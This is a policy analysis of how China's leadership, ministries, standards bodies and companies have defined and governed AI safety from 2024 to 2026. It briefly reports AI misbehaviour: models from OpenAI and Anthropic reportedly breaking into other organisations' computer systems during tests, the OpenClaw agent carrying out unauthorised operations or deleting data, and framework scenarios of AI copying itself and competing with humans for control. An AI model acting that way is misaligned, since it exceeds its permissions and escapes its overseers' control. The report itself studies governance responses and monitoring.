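Two later sessions covered subjects that arguably involve AI, though neither had AI or AI safety in its title. On 28 November 2025 the Politburo studied the governance of the online environment, with Shi Jianzhong, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, as lecturer. This is the CAC's main area of responsibility and corresponds to item 40 of the Decision. On 30 January 2026 the subject was future industries, and the lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. According to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi spoke there about using China's comparative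 advantages and making steady progress.

The twenty-fifth session, on 28 April 2026, covered natural disaster prevention and relief, and the monitoring and emergency language seems to come from that field.

The twenty-seventh session, on 30 July 2026, was about the armed forces. According to the Politburo's readout, Xi told members to expand the military use of unmanned and intelligent technologies and gradually build an "intelligentised" military system. Xinhua's account does not mention the risks of such weapons or the need to keep humans in control of them. The omission is notable because Xi had called for controllable AI, though a public summary of a session on military strength, issued just before Army Day, was unlikely to include such a warning.

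State media never reported the twenty-sixth session, according to The Epoch Times' *中共政治局第26次集体学习秘而不宣* (2026). The newspaper is hostile to the party, but the numbering supports this claim because the twenty-fifth session took place in April and the next one Xinhua announced was the twenty-seventh. AI was the subject of one of the 25 sessions whose topics are public, and the topics of two others are unknown. No session after the twenty-seventh seems to have become public by early December 2026. That four-month gap is longer than any on the newspaper's list, so a session may have gone unreported.

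### The Politburo meeting of 30 July 2026

Earlier on the day of the military session, the Politburo held a full meeting on the economy. It called for the country to "deepen" AI Plus (人工智能+), develop new forms of an "intelligent economy", and improve the AI governance system (完善人工智能治理体系). AI Plus is a state programme for spreading AI through industry and public services. These statements carry more authority than anything Xi said at the 2025 study session because they came from the Politburo as a whole.

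The 2026 governance clause is ten characters long and comes at the end of a sentence about modernising industry and funding basic research. The Politburo named no agency or date. "Governance" (治理) is also a broader word than "supervision", and can cover technical standards, ethics committees, company self-regulation and diplomacy as well as rules that a regulator enforces. In its April 2023 sentence on general AI, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to preventing risks. In 2026 it did not mention any danger connected with AI.

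The Politburo's use of the verb "improve" doesn't show that the AI safety supervision system ordered by the Third Plenum was in place by then. China already had some form of AI governance system, including registration rules for chatbots, and the Politburo could ask for improvements to that broader system whether or not the narrower one was finished.

The pairing has some value as a signal. AI Plus gives ministries and provinces a reason to put AI into as many factories, offices and public services as they can, and officials might have treated safety rules as an obstacle to that. By placing governance in the same sentence as AI Plus, the Politburo told them that the two were supposed to advance together, though it left them to work out what to do when the two conflict.

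At the same meeting, the Politburo called the Fifth Plenum for October 2026, with party discipline as its main subject, according to the CCP Central Committee's full readout. A new collective order on AI was therefore unlikely to follow soon.

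## How party study guides, ministers and diplomats explained the line

In July 2024 the Central Committee ordered an AI safety supervision system without defining AI safety, and the Politburo has not publicly defined it since. Officials carrying out the order needed to know which dangers it covered. Party publishers, ministers, state media and diplomats have all offered explanations, which differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

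### The party's study guide

After a plenum, party publishers issue study materials that give members the approved reading of its Decision. One is a book of questions and answers compiled by two publishing houses, one belonging to the party's Propaganda Department and the other to its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. The book cannot add anything to the Decision, but an official who wanted a safe explanation of a phrase would probably look there first. CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* contains excerpts from the book in Chinese and English.

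Question 97 asks why China must establish an AI safety supervision system, and the answer gives three reasons. One is that AI has entered a period of explosive growth, led by large models and generative AI. The answer says AI might change the structure of employment, upset laws and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, so regulation should be forward-looking and preventive.

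Another reason is economic. The study guide said China should develop and govern AI at the same time and avoid "development first, governance later" (先发展、后治理), a phrase that echoes a common Chinese description of industrial pollution. It called on officials to assess every "disruptive innovation" for loopholes and blind spots and to deal promptly with any they found. Read literally, this is a demanding standard, but the guide did not say who would do the assessing or whether it would happen before a product's release.

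The remaining reason is diplomatic. The compilers noted that the United States had set AI safety standards, the European Union had written regulations, and Britain had held a summit. They wrote that China should help lead global governance and oppose "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), a phrase for American restrictions on a narrow set of advanced technologies.

The answer on AI lists no measures and mentions no ministry, law, test or licence. Elsewhere in the book, the answer on the social credit system ends with five measures, beginning with legislation, and the one on adapting to climate change sets out three groups of tasks. The most likely explanation for the difference is that nobody had yet settled how the AI safety system would work.

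The risks in the guide do not fit either of the early foreign readings very well. Sheehan thought the party had large threats to public safety in mind, but the guide's risks include changes in employment and breaches of privacy, which do not injure people the way epidemics or industrial accidents do. Hutong Research thought Beijing saw AI governance mainly as content control, but the guide does not mention forbidden content in this answer. It does refer to security risks that are "difficult to foresee" (难以预料), which could include frontier AI risk. It also cites the British summit, where frontier models were the main subject, as a parallel to what China was doing.

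The study guide calls AI *anquan* an important part of the Overall National Security Outlook, Xi's doctrine that national security extends far beyond military and intelligence matters. This classification must have been fairly new, because the answer to question 95 lists 16 fields of national security, from politics to the polar regions, and AI is not among them. For Xi's view of AI risk, the guide uses his statement from the 2018 study session, in which he tied the subject to national security.

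*Anquan* (安全) is hard to translate. The Chinese text uses it throughout, but CSIS's English version uses "AI safety" in the question and mostly "AI security" in the answer, and it calls Britain's AI Safety Summit an "AI Security Summit".

Question 95 also calls for officials to connect the monitoring, analysis, warning and handling of national security risks, so that the state acts before harm occurs. In April 2025 Xi asked for nearly the same sequence for AI. That sequence resembles disaster management, but the party was already using it for national security in general, so Xi's request is weaker evidence than it seemed that he was thinking of physical disasters.

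### Later explanations from scholars, regulators and state media

Scholars soon began to propose the missing measures. Zhang and Li (2025) wrote *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* for a journal series on studying the plenum. They work at the industrial economics institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. They wanted government agencies to lead supervision, with help from markets and communities. They also described the new system as a first step towards removing institutional constraints and releasing new sources of growth. This is an unusual argument for safety regulation, but it suited a Decision that was mostly about economic reform.

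Party writers continued to link AI to national security. In June 2026 an article on the opinion pages of *People's Daily* called AI a "key variable" (关键变量) affecting national security and cited the same 2018 statement by Xi in support. Xi had not mentioned national security in his 2025 paragraph on AI risk, but the writers evidently did not take this as an instruction to drop the connection.

A month later Xinhua published a commentary on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he had called for measures against loss of control and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's four reporters wrote that such measures would not shackle development. They also warned against AI that escapes control and turns on human welfare (失控反噬人类福祉), which sounds close to what Western researchers fear. But their examples of the dangers of neglecting risk were biased algorithms that widen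 the digital divide, "information cocoons" that trap people in one point of view, and misuse of data, all of which had worried Chinese regulators for years. The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), therefore may not always refer to an AI system that resists its operators. It is an everyday word that also covers skidding cars and epidemics.

Officials responsible for cybersecurity have come closer to the technical meaning. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, told a press conference that AI posed five kinds of security risk, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The keywords attached to the article include AI agents, explainability, permissions and loss of control. These are mostly about how AI systems behave, whereas the examples the CAC's director chose in August 2024 were mostly about data and content.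 Keywords are only weak evidence of what Wang meant, however.

The third version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* followed on 14 September. It separately covers the risks of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and of embodied AI, such as robots. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said earlier internet rules mostly dealt with behaviour and information that people had brought from the physical world into a virtual one, whereas an agent's actions online can now affect the physical world. On this account, AI *anquan* includes accidents that a machine causes. This reading fits the Decision, where AI appears beside food and workplace safety rules, better than anything in the study guide does.

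The Framework is guidance, not law. Wen compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company, and thought companies would also follow it to win customers' trust.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and head of China's main civilian intelligence service, published an article on AI in *Zhongguo Wangxin* (中国网信), the CAC's magazine. The article is the most detailed account of AI risk by any senior Chinese security official since the plenum. It is not binding, but Chen's ministry can investigate people and companies.

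Caixin printed the opening, in which Chen quoted Xi's April 2025 call to improve the institutions for supervising AI. Chen then sorted Xi's guidance into eight points, according to the English translation in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). The first presents AI as a strategic industry, and the second treats innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. So even China's intelligence chief introduced AI as an opportunity before turning to its dangers.

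The Chinese text of the six risks, which the financial site JRJ carried, puts them in this order:

| Risk | What Chen described | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, generated posts and automated accounts that spread political rumours and stir up conflict | "Hostile forces" and others with bad motives |
| Cyberattack | Models that find software flaws in bulk and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure | Some states and organisations |
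| Espionage | Automated collection of state data, trade secrets and personal information | Foreign intelligence agencies, helped by careless Chinese users |
| Foreign monopoly | Entity lists, technology controls, control of standards and closed ecosystems | Countries with a lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible | Faulty systems and outdated rules |
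| Warfare | AI that improves sensing, judgment and strikes | Rival armed forces |

Chen wrote that by June 2026 AI products had more than 500 million users in China and their daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. He used these figures to introduce the political risk that propaganda campaigns, which once needed many people, could now be run cheaply and in bulk. He wrote that this directly threatened China's political system and ideology.

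On cyberattacks, Chen cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase in which AI would attack and defend against AI. On espionage, he warned that Chinese people were putting sensitive material into foreign AI products, and that outsiders could take over devices through an open-source agent nicknamed "Lobster" (龙虾), which was popular in early 2026. On warfare, he cited Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel, where he thought AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one.

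Five of the six risks come mainly from an adversary or a rival state. The sixth, social governance, is mainly about unintended AI failures, specifically bias and unclear responsibility. Chen's *anquan* is therefore best translated as "security" nearly everywhere.

Chen did not include loss of control over AI among the six. The nearest passages concern automated decisions for which no one is clearly responsible and agents that an outsider can hijack. Neither describes a system that acts on its own against its operators' wishes. Xi had spoken publicly about loss of control two months earlier, so Chen could have included it without political risk. He may have thought that it belonged to another agency, or that it was too remote for a ministry whose main job is catching spies. He also left out biological weapons, although he covered cyberattacks at length.

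China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), which summarises the whole article in English, does not mention loss of control either. According to this summary, Chen's control system would have the following parts:

- closer coordination between government departments
- stronger security reviews
- an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning
- research on AI trends, basic principles, chips and software
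- specific laws on the research, development, application and oversight of AI

The platform would handle monitoring and warning, two of the steps Xi requested in April 2025. Laws on research and development would go further, since they could apply to a company while it was still building a model. It is unclear what the security reviews would examine, and they could as easily cover foreign suppliers as dangerous models. Chen treated chip research as a form of security because it would reduce the harm from foreign restrictions.

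Chen also acknowledged that laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms often lagged behind AI, which made it hard to form an effective system of supervision. The Central Committee had told officials to establish one more than two years earlier, yet Chen, a minister who would expect a share in running it, wrote as though it did not yet exist. This is not conclusive, because ministers who want new laws have a reason to describe the old ones as weak. But Chen called for faster construction of a system for preventing and controlling AI security risks (人工智能安全风险防治体系), a different name from the Decision's.

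### The Foreign Ministry and the American calls for a slowdown

The day before Chen's article appeared, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. On 14 September, ten days before Xi and Donald Trump were due to meet, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the proposed slowdown.

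Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesman, replied with a warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as translated in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, presented this reply and Chen's article as somewhat contradictory, because China was warning about AI while dismissing American calls to slow it down.

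The Chinese wording suggests a narrower target. Sputnik's Chinese service, part of a Russian state news agency, reported that Guo spoke of "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各種威脅敘事). It also included the reporter's question, omitted from Xinhua's English report, which asked about the slowdown together with a claim that China's strength in AI could threaten American national security. Xinhua's Russian report also included that claim and attributed it to Amodei. In reply to that question, "threat narratives" could well mean talk of a threat from China rather than from AI.

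Guo's only other point was that all sides should promote open and inclusive AI for everyone's benefit, which was close to the ministry's usual line. In June his colleague Mao Ning had said that AI should not become an "arena of confrontation", as reported in Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Guo did not say whether China would slow down, or that the dangers of AI were imaginary. His answer can fairly be read as a refusal to endorse the American proposal, but it does not show that Beijing considers worries about AI safety scaremongering.

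Amodei's letter gave Chinese officials reasons to be suspicious. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), he wanted the two countries to agree on a "speed limit" for AI, or at least not to use it to develop biological weapons. He also repeated that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. Many people in China took this as the leader in a race asking the runner-up to slow down too. In Chen's terms, the letter combined a response to AI risk with a foreign monopoly, which he had listed as a risk in itself. Trump was at least as dismissive. On the day of Guo's reply, he wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president.

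Guo's second answer, on 15 September, had quite a different tone. A reporter asked him to expand on his earlier remarks and say how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. According to the Chinese text from Yicai, a financial news outlet, Guo said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly governments must improve measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). His answer did not address biological weapons.

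That clause is word for word from Xi's July speech in Shanghai, but the repetition is easy to miss in English because the translations differ. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that worries about superhuman AI, quotes Xi as wanting to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes Guo as wanting to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". Someone reading the two English versions might mistake the spokesman's quotation of Xi for a separate ministry position.

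Guo also took most of the rest from Xi, including the four kinds of rules from the 2025 study session and the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable". His only new evidence was the updated Framework from the day before. He closed by saying that individual countries or companies could hardly find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. Three American executives had proposed a slowdown, and this argument made it easier to turn them down without disputing the danger that had prompted their proposal.

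### Where the accounts agree and where they differ

| Subject | Study guide, 2024 | Chen, September 2026 | Foreign Ministry, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Yes | No | No |
| Privacy and personal data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strain on laws and ethics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political rumours | No | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | No |
| Warfare | No | Yes | No |
| Biological weapons | No | Not among the six risks | Guo did not answer the question |
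| AI out of control | No | Not among the six risks | Yes, in Xi's words |
| Foreign technology barriers | Yes | Yes | By implication |

The only item in all three accounts is foreign technology barriers, which come from other governments' actions against China rather than from AI itself. Both domestic accounts include privacy and the strain on laws and ethics. Political rumours and espionage are plainly concerns of the Ministry of State Security.

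The Foreign Ministry's diplomats do discuss warfare, though the ministry didn't mention it in September. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that in June Shen called military AI an irreversible trend and said its responsible use mattered for humanity's common security. He was asking other governments for restraint. Chen, who was giving Chinese officials a reason to catch up, described the same trend as a contest in which whoever has the better algorithms gains the initiative on the battlefield.

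Guo used *anquan* (安全) in both senses in one sentence. In Xinhua's English version, China holds to the bottom line of "security" so that AI will be "safe", but the Chinese word is the same both times. The wording suits diplomacy because foreign listeners who care about AI accidents and Chinese officials who care about hostile states can both approve of it.

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the high-technology department at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, described the government's plans on 3 November 2026. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), Wang said the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. New rules would come with transition periods and "sandboxes", in which companies can experiment under supervision. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose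 safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised to monitor AI's effect on employment and support workers harmed by it. Employment was the first social harm listed in the study guide, but Chen and Guo had both left it out.

The ifeng article, not Wang, linked the announcement to recent cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Such cases show why it matters which department defines *anquan*, which the Decision left open. If a Chinese company's model escaped from a test in the same way, the planner's disclosure rule could require the company to report it, but Chen's six risks would give his platform much less reason to look for such an escape unless a foreign power was involved.

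## Laws, plans and institutions that followed at home

By December 2026, China's legislature had passed one clause on AI risk, in a cybersecurity law. The government had included AI in its five-year plan and national emergency plan, and a standards committee had published three editions of a guide to the dangers of AI. Only the voluntary documents discuss frontier AI risk in detail, and the binding ones barely address it.

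Two leadership texts set the agenda. In its July 2024 Decision, the Central Committee ordered an AI safety supervision system, and in April 2025 Xi asked for four kinds of rules and for monitoring, warning and emergency response. There appears to be no public list matching later measures to either text, and NPC Observer thought it "highly unlikely" that the legislature would ever publish one for the Decision. Any link therefore has to be inferred from shared wording, citations and dates.

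Most of China's binding AI rules still concern content, labelling and registration. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026) describes a recent addition, a regulation on AI companions that took effect on 15 July 2026.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The law dates from 2016 and sets security duties for companies that run networks, apps and critical infrastructure. Under its new Article 20, which covers AI, the state "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment, and security supervision" (加强风险监测评估和安全监管). The English is the University of Hong Kong's translation, and the Chinese is from the CCP Central Committee's newspaper.

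The last four characters, *anquan jianguan*, also appear in the Decision's phrase for the AI safety supervision system. But the lawmakers left out "system" (制度) and wrote "strengthen" where the Central Committee had written "establish". The article also includes monitoring from Xi's April 2025 sequence, but not warning or emergency response.

The rest of Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, build computing and data infrastructure, improve ethical norms and promote the use of AI. It places duties only on the state, so a company cannot violate it. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the same amendment raised the law's top fine tenfold to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure, and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for other network operators. These fines punish cybersecurity failures, such as a large data leak. An AI company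 might be fined if hackers stole its users' data, but Article 20 would not let regulators fine it for releasing a model that gives accurate advice on making a pathogen.

Readers have disagreed about the clause's purpose. The Library of Congress presented it as state support for AI and left out the words on risk. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* also emphasises support, though it mentions improving the security of AI programs. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) put safety in the headline. Three of the clause's five parts promote AI and two restrain it, so neither reading is unreasonable, but the restraining parts assign no agency a specific task. The clause's main practical value is probably that a regulator who wanted to write binding rules on AI testing could now cite a national law in support.

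### A general AI law that has not arrived

In its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, the State Council said it would submit a draft AI law to the NPC Standing Committee. In 2025 it replaced the bill with a promise to advance legislative work for AI's "healthy development", according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), which described the general AI law as stalled.

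Officials have continued to promise work on AI legislation without setting a date. At the NPC's annual session in March 2026, the Standing Committee promised to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. It had made a similar promise a year earlier, but the 2026 version gave AI its own sentence. The justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research and legislation. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, concluded that a comprehensive law was not imminent and predicted more AI clauses in existing laws instead. In November 2026 an official at the economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation without naming a bill.

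Some Chinese lawyers defend adding AI clauses to existing laws. Zhang Yanlai, who heads a law firm in Zhejiang province, told Caixin that this was more practical while a comprehensive law was not ready. China Media Project described the strategy as one of "small incisions" (小切口), which lets officials adjust rules as the technology changes. It works well for familiar harms, since legislators can add a clause on AI to a privacy law. It works less well for frontier AI risk, because no existing law is an obvious place for a duty to test whether a new model could help somebody make a weapon.

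Legal scholars have drafted laws that would go further, though none is a government bill. A group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the third version of its model AI law in March 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the draft keeps a licensing system for high-risk uses and would protect whistleblowers who report, for example, that a company has deliberately distorted its safety assessments. Scholars at Nanjing University prefer a short "basic law" that leaves the details to later regulations. Concordia AI reported on further expert drafts in October 2026.

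In October 2026 China also introduced export controls on AI. Concordia AI judged that they did not mean the end of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The controls bind companies, but they cover what leaves the country, not how developers test models at home.

### What the 15th Five-Year Plan adds

The National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. The plan mentions AI 30 times, mostly in connection with chips, computing power, data and the use of AI in industry. The previous plan referred only once, briefly, to AI safety technology. The new one calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, better laws and ethical guidelines, and risk management throughout an AI system's life. It also calls for frameworks covering "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", which closely match the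 steps Xi had listed.

In the newsletter's translation, the first step is "safety" monitoring, which is less ambiguous than the "technology" monitoring Xi had spoken of. But the planners did not make the dangers much clearer. Their only examples were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, which Chinese regulators already handled. According to the newsletter, general wording is sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is fair, but the planners did choose to give examples, and they did not include frontier AI risk.

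The planners also treat AI as a tool for public security. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) quotes a draft passage promising wider use of AI in "security governance" to improve early warning, command and immediate response. The wording is close to that of the risk passage, but the purpose is nearly the opposite because AI is used here for monitoring. A count of references to AI and *anquan* in the Plan would therefore combine both purposes.

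Governments at every level have to carry out the Plan, but it gives regulators no power to fine companies. At the same session, the planning agency promised to accelerate "an AI safety risk prevention and control framework". In his annual work report, Premier Li Qiang called for better AI governance, the first such call in a work report, and praised China's open-source models at greater length.

Provinces then write their own versions. The government of Chongqing, a municipality with provincial rank, issued its AI development plan for 2026–2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, on 31 July 2026. Its goals for 2030 include a "basically sound" (基本健全) safety governance system and regulatory framework, a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan, and a usage rate above 90% for AI devices and agents. The industrial goals are measurable, but almost any set of rules could pass as basically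 sound. The 2030 date is a year later than the Central Committee's deadline for the whole Decision. This may only reflect the five-year planning calendar, and Chongqing was not setting a date for the national system.

### Monitoring and warning

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is China's most detailed official account of AI risk. TC260, the standards committee that works with the CAC, released it on 9 September 2024, seven weeks after the Decision. The framework includes the possibility that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. China Media Project noted that this scenario came at the end of a long list of more ordinary dangers, such as hallucination, crime, leaked secrets and foreign interference with supply chains.

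SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, during China's annual cybersecurity week. TC260 issued it with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. It sorts dangers into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society. It also proposes grading AI systems by where and on what scale people use them, and by how intelligent they are. Regulators could use these grades to decide which developers should face stricter duties, but the Framework itself does not impose any.

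The second version went further on frontier AI risk. It made "prevent loss of control" a governance principle and warned that models absorb knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons during training. It also addressed the misuse of open-source models, which matters particularly in China because its leading developers release so many. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpreted the second version as a sign of growing concern about both open-source misuse and loss of control.

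But the Framework is guidance, and nobody enforces it. China Media Project called the first version "more a roadmap — or even a wishlist". That version's remedies included making AI models explainable, which researchers did not know how to do, and advising the public to read service agreements carefully. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has avoided rushing out new binding rules since its 2023 generative AI measures, and uses the yearly editions to keep its influence. The third edition, released in September 2026, is also non-binding.

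The standards under the Framework have more practical force but cover less. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for generative AI services published in April 2025, calls for developers to check a model for 31 risks before release, document its training data and plan for monitoring afterwards. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but in practice it supplies the criteria for the assessments that public chatbots must pass. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the 31 risks concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The latest precedent they found on weapons or self-replication was a draft from February 2024.

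Standards work has since addressed frontier AI risk more directly. In early 2026 China's main AI standards body set up a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks and agents to its benchmark, as AI Safety in China reported. TC260 drafted guidelines on the security of AI browsers that summer and took comments until 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on AI Browser Security Practice* (2026). Government researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported in November 2025 that they had tested 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code.

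#### The OpenClaw warnings

The response to OpenClaw in early 2026 shows roughly how monitoring and warning work in practice. The open-source agent, nicknamed "Lobster", spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that the agent might carry out unauthorised operations if it was given misleading instructions, badly configured or taken over by an attacker. In March CNCERT warned that it could misunderstand a user and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down if they found any.

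This followed the sequence Xi had described and took only weeks. Existing cybersecurity bodies handled it, which suggests that China can do some AI monitoring without a new agency. But OpenClaw was already in wide use, and ordinary users could see its failures. Monitoring an unreleased model for a dangerous ability would require access to the developer's own tests, which the OpenClaw warnings did not.

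Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the nearest thing to a regular public check on frontier risk in Chinese AI. Concordia AI is outside the government and cannot make companies act on its findings. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched the platform's second version in July. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

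### Emergency response

In February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, the general plan for disasters and other emergencies. It lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". The plan binds governments and their departments but sets no requirements for AI companies, and the AI entry does not describe an AI emergency.

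Zhang and colleagues concluded from the list that Chinese authorities were seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, meaning events as destructive as a major natural disaster. The other items listed alongside AI give this conclusion some support, and Sheehan's similar argument about the Decision had the same kind of support. But the list also includes network data security, where a typical failure is a leak rather than mass casualties. It is safer to conclude that officials expected AI incidents serious enough to need a state response.

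TC260 supplied more detail in its emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They then take a company through the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law:

- prevention and preparedness, including plans written in advance
- monitoring and early warning, preferably with automatic checks on what users ask and what the model answers
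- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction, including a review of how the response went

The incidents covered include cyberattacks that AI generates, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. Like the Framework, the guidelines are voluntary.

#### What the emergency system lacks

Zhang and colleagues found the early phases underdeveloped. They compared the problem to fire safety, where building codes prevent fires and fire escapes only limit the losses. China requires assessments before release, but they do not test for abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Regulators have not set a level of ability at which extra safeguards become compulsory, or required developers to set their own.

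As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to act if a model becomes dangerous enough. Each developer sets thresholds above its current model's abilities and says how it will test for them and what it will do when a model reaches each one. For example, if a model made harmful biological agents noticeably easier to obtain, the developer might tighten security, limit access or not release the model at all. Zhang and colleagues want the government to require such a policy and a set of catastrophic-risk tests as part of the registration that public chatbots already need.

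This proposal has the advantage of using an existing process. Chinese developers could also copy a domestic framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can stop further development or release. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control in detail.

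The main weakness is that a policy works only as well as its tests and thresholds, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their plan would rely heavily on companies checking themselves. They argue for legal duties because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, citing Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

They give another problem less attention in their paper. One emergency measure they suggest is suspending access to the dangerous model, but no company can do that once people have downloaded it. China's leaders want the country to lead in open models, so prevention before release matters more there than in a country whose best models stay on company servers.

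In March 2026 Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed a mechanism for AI security emergencies that would bring together several departments and hold regular drills. His proposal suggests that he thought the general emergency plan was not enough.

### The safety association and the company pledges

In August 2024 Sheehan suggested watching for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, credit leading Chinese AI thinkers with building it and call it pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI. The association has no power to license a model, demand test results or stop a release. It could supply advice and tests to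 a regulator, but it is not the regulatory body that some foreign readers expected from the Decision.

Companies had already made their first joint pledges in December 2024, when 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, including with simulated attacks, and manage vulnerabilities promptly. In July 2025 the association convened a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that updated the pledges, and five more companies signed. The new text asks signatories to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, but the phrase is vague.

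No public body enforces the pledges, and outsiders can verify little. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not released the findings. The Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI also promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the end of 2025. Eight of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul had broken the same promise, so the failure was not peculiar to China.

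Some companies have since changed how they work. In its September and October 2026 briefings, Concordia AI reported a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence at Kimi. These changes are more concrete than the pledges, but it is hard to say whether they resulted from the pledges, commercial caution or pressure from regulators.

### From the leadership's phrases to the measures

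| Leadership's phrase | Measure, issuer and date | Operative wording | Does it bind, and who enforces it? | Frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20; NPC Standing Committee, 28 October 2025 | Strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision | Binds the state in general terms; no penalty for companies | Not mentioned |
| Laws and regulations | General AI law; no bill by December 2026 | "Legislative research" | Not yet | Only in scholars' proposals |
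| Policies and institutional arrangements | 15th Five-Year Plan; NPC, March 2026 | Safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Binds governments; their superiors check | Not among the examples |
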